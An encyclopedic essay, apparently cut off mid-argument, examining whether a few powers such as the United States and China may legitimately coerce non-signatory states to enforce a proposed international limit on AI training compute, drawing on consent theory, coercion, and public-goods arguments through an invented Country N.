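# The moral legitimacy of a few powers coercing all other states for global safety

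## The question, the basic distinctions and a test case

The legitimacy of global safety enforcement is a problem in political philosophy and international ethics. It concerns whether a few powerful states may make other states obey a limit on a dangerous technology without their agreement. Philosophers have long asked what gives anyone the right to rule anyone else. The question is more pressing when one careless country could harm everybody, because a limit then protects people only if it holds everywhere. But a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that join it, so a single capable state can escape the limit by declining to sign.

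Governments have tolerated gaps of this sort in controls on nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. The treaty survived these four failures because one more nuclear arsenal, though bad, does not by itself end the world. Some advocates of limits on artificial intelligence (AI) think no such gaps can be tolerated in their case, because they worry about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, hold that a single superintelligence in the hands of any non-signatory would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. They also estimate that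 if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Those estimates date from 2025, and the exact months should not be relied on. The argument depends only on somebody else getting there. If that would happen and the danger is real, there is a strong reason to stop outsiders. But a strong reason to do something does not by itself give anyone the right to do it, and much of the difficulty lies in that difference.

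### The right to rule, and what it differs from

People who argue about legitimacy often mean different things by it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two senses. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, where ruling means making rules and trying to secure compliance by attaching costs to disobedience or benefits to obedience. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right.

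People can accept an authority that has no right to rule and reject one that does. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments recognised one another's claims in Africa with hardly any consultation of Africans, and much of European opinion considered the arrangement proper. Colonial rule therefore had sociological legitimacy in Europe, but by almost any current moral account it had no right behind it. An honest electoral commission, by contrast, keeps its right to declare the result even when half the country believes it rigged the count. So if 150 governments approved of a safety regime led by the United States and China, their approval would bear on how long the regime might last, but it would not settle whether the regime had a right to rule the governments that did not approve.

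A right to rule also differs from the permissibility of a single act. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, an institution's right to rule means that its officials are morally justified in making rules and securing compliance with them, and that those who live under the rules have "content-independent" reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. Such reasons hold whatever people think of a particular rule. For example, someone who joins a club has a reason to follow its rules because she agreed to, even if she doesn't find each one sensible.

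A passer-by who snatches the car keys from a drunk driver acts rightly, but she does not thereby gain any authority over when he may drive next month, and he has no reason to obey her further instructions just because they are hers. Legitimate authority can also be used wrongly, as when a court with every right to judge a case orders a cruel and needless eviction. Like the passer-by, two great powers might be justified in stopping one reckless project and still have no right to decide for everyone, year after year, which projects count as reckless. Showing that an emergency would justify one intervention is therefore not enough to justify a permanent regime.

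Legality is a separate matter. In 1816 a British vessel seized a French slave ship, *Le Louis*, off West Africa. The High Court of Admiralty in London reversed the seizure the following year, ruling that Britain had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime without a treaty. The judge, Sir William Scott, added that nobody may force the way to the liberation of Africa by trampling on the independence of other states. Most people today would probably call the seizure a good deed, yet Scott may well have had the law right. For centuries the law of nations also recognised conquest as a title to territory, so conquerors became the lawful rulers of people who owed them nothing. Buchanan and Keohane regard the view that legitimacy is the same as international legality, understood as the consent of states, as increasingly discredited, though the role of consent needs a separate argument.

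Buchanan and Keohane developed their definition with bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund in mind. These bodies for the most part do not wield coercive power, and their major actions require the consent of states, so Buchanan and Keohane chose a fairly weak notion of legitimacy. That standard may be too weak for an institution that authorises air strikes on countries outside it, since such an institution claims much more authority.

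### The draft agreement of 2025

No regime of this kind exists for AI. In June 2026, Miotti (2026) was still calling for one in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, and the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 has so far set no limit on training. The most detailed proposal so far is a paper by Scher and three co-authors, which contains a full draft agreement of fifteen articles with commentary. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. They call the draft's numbers best guesses and concede that the political will to adopt it is missing.

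The text has not changed much since. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, covers the same fifteen articles as the current draft. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the same title. It keeps the same thresholds and governing body, and refers readers to the original appendix for the articles.

The draft limits AI by limiting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first need a report to a Coalition Technical Body and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model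 can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, whereas inspectors can measure compute. To allow this, parties would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities.

Under Article II, any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A government outside the coalition that trained a better medical model at 2 x 10^24 FLOP would therefore be classed with one trying to build a superintelligence, unless the Technical Body had granted it an exception. The Technical Body can grant exceptions for medical technology, among other things, but it belongs to the coalition.

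An Executive Council holds power in the coalition. Its first members are the United States and China, which MIRI's summary says would make up the Council "initially and perhaps ultimately". The Council acts by consensus, each member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, and only the Council can amend the agreement. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. Even a state that signs would therefore submit to rules that two other states can rewrite. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on practical grounds, arguing that it reflects where AI development happens and that a small council can respond quickly. They leave room for more members and expect governments to bargain over the seats.

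States that do not sign get no seat and face restrictions on advanced chips. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate the kinds of AI hardware that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. This restriction is "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Article VI sets a presumption of denial for any sale to non-parties of AI chips or the machines that make them. It also requires authorisation before non-parties can buy other advanced chips, defined broadly enough to include anything made at the 28-nanometre level or finer. The commentary mentions also stopping non-parties from renting chips remotely or using AI models over the internet. Scher and colleagues present these restrictions partly as an incentive to join, since joining gives a country access.

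Article XII applies when these barriers fail. If credible evidence shows that anyone, inside or outside the coalition, is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to try, any single party may take "Protective Actions". These include cyber operations to sabotage the work, seizure of chips, and military attack on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first. The action must be necessary and proportionate, must not be a pretext for conquest or regime change, and must stop when the threat does. The acting state must publicly state its purpose and the conditions for ending it. It must also minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a loose promise. Other parties agree not to retaliate.

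The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. The two states best able to carry out a strike are the Council's two founding members, and Council decisions need consensus, so a finding against an American strike would seem to need an American vote. The draft's commentary does not discuss this difficulty.

A party may withdraw from the coalition on twelve months' notice, but during that year it must give up its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them, and Article XV keeps it liable to Protective Actions from then on. A state's consent therefore makes no difference to the most important matter, its exposure to force. States that signed, withdrew or never joined would all face the same force for the same conduct.

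A rival approach relies on deterrence instead of an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A great power that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattack and perhaps eventually by strikes on data centres. They also recommend keeping chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Deterrence needs no council or common threshold, and each state acts for its own security. The approach therefore makes a much smaller moral claim, at most that certain acts of sabotage are permissible, and some of it reads more like a prediction than a claim of permission. The institution that Scher and colleagues propose needs a right to rule, because it would make rules for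 the world and punish disobedience.

### Kinds of coercion

Most people think of coercion as threatening someone with harm unless they comply. Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, calls this narrow coercion and argues that it misses much of what needs justifying. A robber who takes a man's wallet by threatening him coerces him in this sense, but a thief who empties the man's house without making a threat leaves him just as unable to carry out his plans. Valentini therefore widens the concept in two steps.

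She begins with interactional coercion, in which one agent foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints on another's freedom, compared with the freedom the other would have had without the intervention. The agent may be a person, a company or a state, and it need not intend the constraint. She then turns to systemic coercion, in which a system of rules constrains people. A market or a caste order can do this even if no single agent has decided that it should. Everyone who sustains the system by complying with it is then responsible, including some who could hardly have avoided complying.

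The draft agreement contains both kinds, in measures of increasing severity. The mildest is withholding chips. This requires no threat, so it would fall outside the narrow definition, but a government that forbids willing sellers to deal with an outsider plainly constrains that outsider. The coalition's rules would also constrain it systemically. Scher and colleagues point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands joined and honoured the embargo, then on Valentini's view it would share responsibility for the embargo's effects, whatever it privately thought of the Council. The next measures are denial of remote computing, then trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans, then cyber sabotage and seizure of hardware, and finally military attack. Miotti's version of the treaty stops well short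 of military attack. He mentions export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

A defender of the regime may object that withholding advanced chips from an outsider is not coercion, because nobody owes the outsider chips. This objection relies on a moralised baseline, which is what the target could rightfully expect. Valentini has good reason to use a different baseline, which is what would have happened without the intervention. The moralised baseline has the odd implication that a justly imprisoned criminal is not coerced. It also implies that coercion can never be justified, since any justified act would no longer count as coercion. On Valentini's account, calling the embargo coercive means only that somebody owes the outsider a justification, and the embargo may still be entirely fair.

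The baseline is harder to fix for a whole system of rules, because it depends on what the world would be like without the limit. If the enforcing powers are right about the danger, everyone might soon die without it, in which case the limit has not reduced anyone's freedom. Valentini grants that such comparisons are difficult and proposes an undemanding test: a system counts as coercive if some agents would be freer under a plausible alternative. An outsider with its own AI programme is very probably such an agent. Even on a pessimistic estimate, the most likely result of any one forbidden training run is that the country gets its model and nothing terrible happens.

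### Country N

An invented case helps test the arguments. Country N is a democracy of 20 million people that never signed the agreement. It starts a training run of 5 x 10^24 FLOP. The enforcing powers put the chance that the run ends in global catastrophe at 1%, and N's scientists put it at 0.001%. The powers may deny N chips, impose sanctions or destroy the data centre.

The run is five times over the limit but small by industry standards. Scher and colleagues give about the same figure for gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. They count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. N's scientists can fairly point out that none of these models caused a global catastrophe.

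The powers can answer that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If that pace held, N's run would achieve after two years what 4.5 x 10^25 FLOP achieved at the start, so the harmlessness of earlier runs of this size would be weaker and weaker evidence that a new one is safe. The agreement's restrictions on research into such algorithms would slow this trend if they worked. In any case, the 1% figure is a strong claim about one run, because the figure of around 10% that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts covers human extinction from all future advances in AI together.

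The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people in the world, the expected toll of the run is 80 million deaths at 1% and 80,000 at 0.001%. Only 200 of those 80,000 expected deaths would fall in N. Even on its own scientists' figure, N would place almost all of the risk on people who have no vote there and who did not consent to the run, just as N did not consent to the limit. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a contested way to reason, and a defender of N may refuse to do it, but N cannot easily describe the run as a purely domestic affair.

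The three responses also differ in speed. Based on the chip speeds and prices that Scher and colleagues give, about 1,000 H100 chips would finish the run in roughly two months and would have cost some $30 million in 2025, which a country of 20 million people can afford. If N already has its chips, an embargo will hamper its next run but do little about this one. Sanctions usually need longer than two months to change a government's mind, although the threat of them might work sooner. Under Article XII, parties should try milder measures first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a two-month run above the threshold could easily qualify. In N's case, therefore, very few of the steps from withholding chips to military attack may be usable.

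## State consent as the source of legitimacy

Country N never signed the agreement, and the most direct argument against the enforcing powers starts from that fact.

1. States govern themselves. Each has the right to decide what happens on its own territory.
2. States are equals, and none has natural authority over another. New obligations between them arise only by agreement.
3. An outsider state has not agreed to the limit.
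4. So the limit does not bind it, and the enforcing powers have no right to make it obey.

If the argument is sound, the powers have no right to rule, so N has no reason to stop at 10^24 FLOP merely because the coalition picked that number. A single act against N might still be justified.

### The rule in law

International law contains nearly the same argument. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, an obligation binds a third state only if that state accepts it expressly and in writing. The first two premises have counterparts in the UN Charter. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, and Article 2(7) bars it from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state".

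International courts have said much the same. *Against Consent* (Guzman, 2012) includes two of their rulings among its leading statements of the view. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice traced the rules that bind states to the states' own free will. In 1986, the International Court of Justice, ruling on Nicaragua's complaint against the United States, held that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments unless that state has accepted it. If a court regarded advanced AI as a kind of armament, the 1986 ruling would be a very strong precedent for N.

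There are exceptions. Article 2(7) does not prevent the Security Council from taking enforcement measures. Article 2(6) directs the UN to ensure that even non-members act on the UN's principles, as far as peace and security require. This is the closest the Charter comes to binding non-members, though strictly the duty it states falls on the UN. Peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), such as the bans on genocide and slavery, bind every state, whatever it has signed. *Law Beyond the State* (Besson 2017) quotes and replies to the legal philosopher Liam Murphy, who thinks the claim that states have legal obligations only if they consent to them is simply false, though it may once have been true.

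The third-party rule also leaves N's general duties unchanged. In the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941, arbitrators held that a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. N could cite Article 34 against the coalition's threshold, inspectors and Council, but not to justify endangering its neighbours.

### What consent protects

The best moral defence of the rule is based on what state consent does for individual people. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, Christiano (2015) takes the cosmopolitan view that individual people, rather than states, are what finally counts. He still puts state consent at the centre, because states are by far the most important means ordinary people have of holding large-scale power to account. International bodies answer to people only through states. If N's parliament accepts a training limit that N's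 voters hate, the voters can elect another parliament, but they can't vote out the Executive Council. N's 20 million people therefore get a say in the limit only through N's consent.

Christiano rejects majority voting for now, though it might look fairer than giving every state a veto. If each state has one vote, a citizen of a tiny state has far more power than a citizen of India. If people vote as one population across borders, large countries can outvote small ones. In a joint vote of Chinese and Vietnamese citizens, Vietnam would in effect live under Chinese decisions. Either method could impose rules that don't fit a country's laws and institutions, on which its people depend for whatever justice they have. The proposed Council has a weaker claim than a majority would, because the United States and China contain only about a fifth of the world's people. Even if their governments represented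 those people perfectly, a minority would be ruling the rest.

Requiring consent also gives weak states some bargaining power. A country with no navy and a small market can refuse to sign, so a government that wants its signature has to find out what it needs. In N's case that might be computing time for medical research or a place on the Technical Body. Even Guzman, who wants less reliance on consent, grants that unanimity guarantees that every affected state prefers the new rule to the available alternatives. *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making. Dissolving the Paradox* (2016) argues that international law-making is full of reasonable disagreement, and that this disagreement justifies requiring consent.

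Lister (2011), in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, defends a narrower claim, which he concedes may be a minority position. Drawing on Locke's idea that legitimate government rests on a contract, he argues that actual consent can legitimate much of international law, though it struggles to legitimate government within a state. Fewer than 200 governments can and do sign treaties, while nobody can collect the signatures of 300 million citizens. Lister makes an exception for peremptory norms, narrowly understood, such as the ban on slavery, which others may enforce without consent. A training threshold that its own drafters expect to revise is nothing like these norms, so on Lister's view it would seem to need N's actual agreement.

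### Governments that do not speak for their people

Suppose now that N is a dictatorship. Its ruler still refuses the limit and builds the data centre with money taken from people who never had a vote. The third-party rule gives the same result as before, which looks like a defect in the rule. Buchanan and Keohane argue that many governments are illegitimate because they systematically violate their citizens' human rights. Such a government can't make an institution legitimate by consenting to it, because it has no legitimacy to transfer. Its refusal should presumably carry no more weight than its consent.

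Defenders of consent can still argue that requiring every state's agreement protects the weak by restraining the strong, whatever we think of particular rulers. Buchanan and Keohane reply that this protection isn't worth giving tyrannies a veto. They add that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from their dominance within them. This is a fair point about the World Trade Organization (WTO), where rules at least partly constrain the strong. It applies less well to the draft AI agreement. The training ban would bind Washington and Beijing too, but Article XII would also give them an agreed procedure for attacking outsiders.

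Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, offers another defence of universal consent. Buchanan and Keohane complain that the view makes no moral demands on states. He answers that it makes an extensive one, because a state that accepts it must not regard an institution that disregards other states' consent as legitimate. That is true, but the demand concerns how governments treat one another, so a ruler could meet it fully and still run prison camps.

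A better reply is that although the dictator does not represent N's people, the governments of the United States and China answer to them even less. China's own citizens also do not choose their leaders in competitive elections, so if consent from an unrepresentative government transfers no legitimacy, half of the founding Council has none to give. Discounting the dictator's refusal therefore removes an objection to the regime without giving it authority. The people of N, who would live under the sanctions, have still not consented.

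Buchanan and Keohane still treat the continuing agreement of democratic, rights-respecting states as a presumptive requirement within a wider standard. They think the presumption can fail, for example when a democracy opposes an institution because it is waging the unjust war that the institution exists to stop. Democratic N gets the benefit of this presumption, but the dictatorship does not. That seems the right place to draw a distinction, though it means that enforcement against the same training run would face a stronger moral objection in the democracy than in the dictatorship.

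### Signatures under pressure

If N signs because its companies cannot otherwise buy chips, its signature would probably still be legally valid. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty only if it was procured by the threat or use of force contrary to the principles of the UN Charter. When states negotiated the Convention, a group of developing countries tried to add economic and political pressure as grounds for voiding a treaty. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration that condemns such pressure but does not void treaties obtained through it. Craven's *The Ends of Consent* observes that the Convention's preamble calls the principle of free consent universally recognised, but that it is less clear what this means. Given how narrow Article 52 is, "free" seems to mean fairly little.

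There is no clear moral reason to count only force as duress. Dougherty (2019) studies duress in which one party penalises another for refusing consent. His example is a customer who agrees to an avant-garde haircut because the hairdresser is threatening him with the scissors. That threat is violent, but a penalty for refusing need not be. The powers would make signing more attractive if they offered N subsidised computing for its hospitals, but they would penalise refusal if they cut N off from chips that companies were willing to sell it. The draft agreement would do some of both. Its restrictions also cover older kinds of chip used in cars and household appliances, so the penalty would extend well beyond AI.

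A reluctant signature can still be valid consent. Pellet points out in *Consenting Is Not Willing* that a state may consent to a rule it does not want. Guzman reports that most developing countries would have preferred to do without the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, but accepted it because WTO membership required it. Buchanan and Keohane go further and call participation in the WTO hardly voluntary for a weak state, given what it would lose by staying out. Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent*, quote Joseph Weiler, who compares most states' consent to what we all do when we upgrade a computer's operating system. If such consent were worthless, much of existing trade law would lose its moral basis, which consent theorists generally don't want to say. They therefore need a standard that requires more than the absence of violence but less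 than perfect freedom.

Christiano tries to supply one. He thinks people's power over an agreement should be proportionate to their stakes in it, meaning how far it could affect their legitimate interests. Ordinary bargaining tends to produce the reverse, because whoever can most easily walk away has the most power and the least at stake, as Marx noticed about employers and workers. Large economies can walk away from trade talks because they have big internal markets, which small economies lack. Christiano quotes the trade scholar Richard Steinberg's finding that in the negotiations that created the WTO, the United States received deeper concessions than it gave, while India, South Korea and Thailand gave much deeper ones than they received.

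Applied to AI safety, the proportionality principle gives N a small say. If everyone on Earth has an equal stake in avoiding a catastrophe, N's people hold a quarter of one percent of the total. A fair process would give them some influence over the world's limit but would not let them decide it, and it would give the two founding powers much less than complete control. Christiano admits that his account is incomplete and does not yet show how to turn such principles into a voting rule. Even so, the draft's allocation of power is far from anything the principle could support.

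He also has a more specific test, on which someone takes unfair advantage of another person if she gets him to do something for her by violating a duty she owes him. A swimmer who could easily save a drowning man but charges him a fortune for it takes unfair advantage, and the man's promise to pay creates little obligation. So whether consent given in exchange for market access is valid depends on whether the powers may rightly withhold that access. If advanced chips are dangerous in uninspected hands, refusing to supply them without inspection breaches no duty, and N's signature is about as valid as that of a laboratory that accepts inspections to get a licence. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and few people think the resulting signatures were worthless. But if the powers deny N ordinary chips that have no bearing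 on superintelligence to make it sign, they are taking unfair advantage of its dependence on them.

Under Article XII, N cannot escape the threat of force by signing, but the threat still affects its choice. N knows that it will not get to train the model either way, so it gives up little by signing and gains some chips. A shopkeeper might join the neighbourhood watch for the same reason if its members were going to search his shop regardless. His membership would be very weak evidence that he accepts their right to search.

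### The holdout

Even freely given consent has a drawback, which Guzman calls the consent problem. If every affected state must agree, only changes that benefit all of them can pass. The requirement blocks bad rules, but it also blocks rules that would help nearly everyone and hurt a few. Governments can gain by holding out, and negotiators often win the last signatures by making the text vaguer. Guzman quotes an article on nonconsensual lawmaking in which Laurence Helfer describes the need for consent as the centuries-old "bedrock understanding" of the international legal system. Guzman thinks the world should rely less on consent now that it faces nuclear weapons and a warming climate.

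Guzman proposes a mild alternative. He wants states to give more weight to soft law, the non-binding norms that international organisations and tribunals produce, even when they have not agreed to them. This falls far short of supporting air strikes. He also doubts that consent secures compliance. *The Consent Problem in International Law* (2011), an earlier version of the article, cites North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

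A defender of consent can reply that N's refusal does not stop the other governments from binding themselves to the limit. N's refusal blocks them only if a limit that leaves out one state is nearly worthless, so the objection depends on that factual claim.

The powers could also pay N to give up the run. By their own estimate, the run's expected death toll is 80 million, and the chips cost about $30 million. Even if N wanted a thousand times that sum for the benefits it would lose, $30 billion would be a very low price for avoiding such a toll. If the powers believe their figures, it is hard to excuse them for using force before making a serious offer. Payment cannot be a complete solution, though, because generous offers would encourage other governments to start building data centres in the hope of being paid too.

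States can also consent to a procedure and accept its results. The European Union, which Guzman treats as the main exception to his complaint, lets its members outvote one another on many questions. Under the Montreal Protocol, a qualified majority can tighten the agreed cuts for every party, including those that voted against the change. These arrangements solve the holdout problem among member states but don't bind a state that refuses to join.

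Christiano offers the most promising compromise. He lists aims that the international community is morally required to pursue, including international security and the avoidance of global environmental catastrophe. Preventing a global AI catastrophe would surely be among them if the danger is real. A state may refuse a treaty that serves such an aim, but it owes the others an adequate explanation. The explanation can be mistaken, but it must fall within the range of reasonable disagreement. It is inadequate if it contradicts the vast majority of scientific opinion, if it is an excuse for letting others carry the burden, or if the state would wreck a workable common solution by insisting on a different one. A state may also refuse if the treaty would place a crushing or severely unfair burden on it. When a state has no adequate explanation, others may pressure it and in some cases coerce it.

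The later discussion of disagreement considers whether N's 0.001% estimate is reasonable. N also has a second explanation that depends less on the science, which is that the agreement lets two governments rewrite its terms at will. Christiano's permission to coerce also assumes that the states that reached the agreement were representative and that they negotiated it fairly. The draft would have difficulty meeting either condition, so his account gives little support to this particular coalition, even though it allows coercing holdouts in principle.

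However, one part of Christiano's case for the freedom to refuse applies poorly to N. He values that freedom because nobody is sure how to solve global problems, and states can experiment with different solutions. This makes sense for climate policy, where a failed carbon market wastes money and other states learn from it, but much less sense if the experiment might kill everyone. N can still reasonably claim the freedom to regulate AI differently, for example by licensing models according to what they can do. Its claim to experiment with dangerous AI itself is weaker, and weakens further as the risk rises.

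### Consent without a signature

Philosophers who find actual consent too rare to ground legitimacy have looked for substitutes. Locke held that a man who travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its laws. Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Hume's objection is even stronger for states, since they cannot leave the planet.

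International law has a form of tacit consent in custom. A general practice that states accept as law binds even those that stayed silent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* explains that a state that persistently objects to a customary rule is not bound by it. N has objected loudly. There is also no custom yet for it to object to, because so many models have already passed the proposed threshold. Peremptory norms bind even states that object, which is part of why *Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law* counts custom as a challenge to the central role of consent. But no peremptory norm covers the proposed threshold, so no state can have acquired a duty under one by staying silent.

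Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to if asked. Surgeons rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient, and most of us think they are right to. Their reliance on it is justified because the patient cannot answer. Democratic N has been asked and has said no. A defender may ask instead what N would accept if it reasoned well. It would probably accept some limit, since even by its own scientists' estimate the run puts nearly all of its risk on people abroad. But then the justification comes from N's reasons to agree, and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing, so the powers might as well appeal to those reasons directly. Hypothetical consent is more useful when N is a dictatorship, because its people really can't answer. They might well welcome a limit on their ruler, but they are less likely to welcome the bombing of their power grid, and a foreign government that claims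 they would should have to show good evidence.

*Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* proposes a substitute for actual consent, which Estlund calls normative consent. Many people think that a duty to obey can arise only from consent, although other duties, such as helping someone in need, often bind us without it. They also accept that consent is sometimes null, for instance when the person who gave it was coerced or uninformed. Estlund asks why refusal can never be null. In his best-known example, a flight attendant helping the injured after a crash tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says, and he refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks that because this refusal is wrong, it doesn't free the passenger, who is under her authority just as if he had agreed to it.

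Someone may object that a person who was never asked has refused nothing. *Normative consent and authority* replies with cases in which a person had no chance to refuse, but would have been wrong to refuse if asked. It would be strange if the passenger escaped his duty merely because the attendant had no time to ask him to agree. This matters here because the powers might prefer not to ask N at all.

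So if N would be wrong to reject the limit, not having signed does not excuse N from it. This applies to the democracy as much as to the dictatorship, since a wrongful refusal is still wrong when voters approve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry similarly holds that others need not respect a state's unreasonable refusal, but Christiano co-wrote it, so it is not independent support for his view.

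The flight attendant's case is easier than N's in one important respect, because she is trained and on the spot, and nobody else is claiming to be in charge. Several bodies could supervise advanced AI, including a UN agency or a wider group of democracies, so N may have a duty to accept some supervision without having a duty to accept a Council of two. Even a duty to obey the Council would not be enough to license an attack. The passenger ought to do as the attendant says, but she is not permitted to break his arm if he refuses to carry bandages. Estlund himself treats authority and the permission to enforce it as separate questions.

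The argument also applies to the enforcing powers, the United States and China. Suppose N and a hundred other governments proposed a supervisory body with a fairer division of power and equally good inspectors, and both powers refused to submit to it because they preferred their own. If that refusal were wrong, it would also be null, and both would be under the authority of the body they had rejected.

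## Safety as a public good and the duty to help provide it

The enforcing powers could accept that N never consented and still claim that N owes them something. Governments that observe the training limit give up profits and perhaps medical advances, and N is safer because they do. If N enjoys that safety while training whatever it likes, it seems to take advantage of them. Many people find similar reasoning persuasive for taxes and vaccination. How well it applies to N depends on what kind of benefit global safety is and whether N gains at the coalition's expense.

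### One careless country among twenty

Economists call a benefit a public good if nobody can exclude others from it and one person's use leaves no less for everyone else. Protection from a global catastrophe fits this description well. If the world avoids a fatal AI accident, N avoids it too, and protecting N doesn't make Norway any less safe. The usual problem with public goods is free riding, where each is tempted to let others provide the good because everyone benefits anyway.

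Public goods differ, however, in how individual efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution. His example is a low island where each resident builds the stretch of dyke along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods even the residents who built high dykes. Under the best-shot rule, the amount equals the largest contribution.

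Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies this kind of distinction to relations between states. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, because as long as the disease survived in one country, it could return to all the others. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Asteroid defence is a best-shot good, since one successful deflection would protect everybody.

AI safety has elements of both a best-shot good and a weakest-link good. A reliable method for controlling superintelligence would be a best-shot good, because one laboratory could find it and publish it. Refraining from dangerous training is closer to a weakest-link good. In a post about countries outside its proposed halt, the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a single incautious project could nullify the caution and sacrifice of every member.

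Suppose, for illustration, that 20 states are capable of dangerous AI development, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of running an unsafe project. The chance that none does so in a given year is 0.98^20, or about 67%. With only two such states, it is 0.98^2, or about 96%. Over ten years, the chance of no unsafe project falls to less than 2% with 20 states and to about 67% with two. This is a strong argument for keeping the number of capable states small.

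The example also shows that the strict weakest-link rule exaggerates N's importance. Under that rule, one careless member makes everyone else's care useless. But in the example, each state that stops raises the chance of a safe year by between one and two percentage points, no matter how many others have already stopped. If N alone refuses, the chance of an unsafe project is 2% a year, or about 18% over a decade. That is bad, but the risk is far lower than with twenty careless states, so N's refusal doesn't make the others' restraint worthless.

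The assumption of independence leaves a lot out. If someone publishes a much more efficient training method, or steals a powerful model and posts it online, many states could become dangerous in the same year. Unsafe projects would then be concentrated in fewer years, with more of them in each. States also react to one another. A government that sees N racing ahead may cut its own safety tests to keep up, so N could add more than its own 2%. A near miss might instead make everyone more careful. Enforcement changes the odds too, since fear of a strike may lead N to hurry or hide its work.

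The states are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. Suppose the United States and China each had a 10% yearly chance of an unsafe project and the other eighteen states had 0.5% each. Stopping all eighteen would leave an 81% chance of a safe year, while stopping only the two great powers would leave a 91% chance. If the largest projects are the most dangerous, the states that propose to do the enforcing should be stopped first.

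### From benefit to duty

The philosophical version of the complaint against N is the principle of fairness, which H. L. A. Hart set out in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). He argued that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. Suppose the fishermen of a village agree to fish only three days a week so that the stock can recover. A man who fishes every day catches more because the others stay ashore, and they have good reason to resent him. John Rawls took up the principle and added that the scheme must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits. By 1971, in *A Theory of Justice*, he no longer thought the principle bound citizens in general.

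Using the principle to justify coercing N takes three steps: the coalition's restraint benefits N; because N benefits, it owes similar restraint; and because N owes this to the states already restraining themselves, they may force it to comply. The third step is easy to overlook. A dinner guest may owe his hosts an invitation in return, but they may not force him to invite them. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a right to have someone do something does not automatically include a right to force him to do it.

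Nozick's better-known objection is that people cannot create a debt by doing someone a favour he never asked for. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and assign each resident a day to entertain the rest. Nozick thought a resident who had sometimes enjoyed the music would still not have to give up a day when his turn came. Similarly, N did not ask Washington and Beijing to stop training large models, and it would perhaps have preferred to buy the resulting models.

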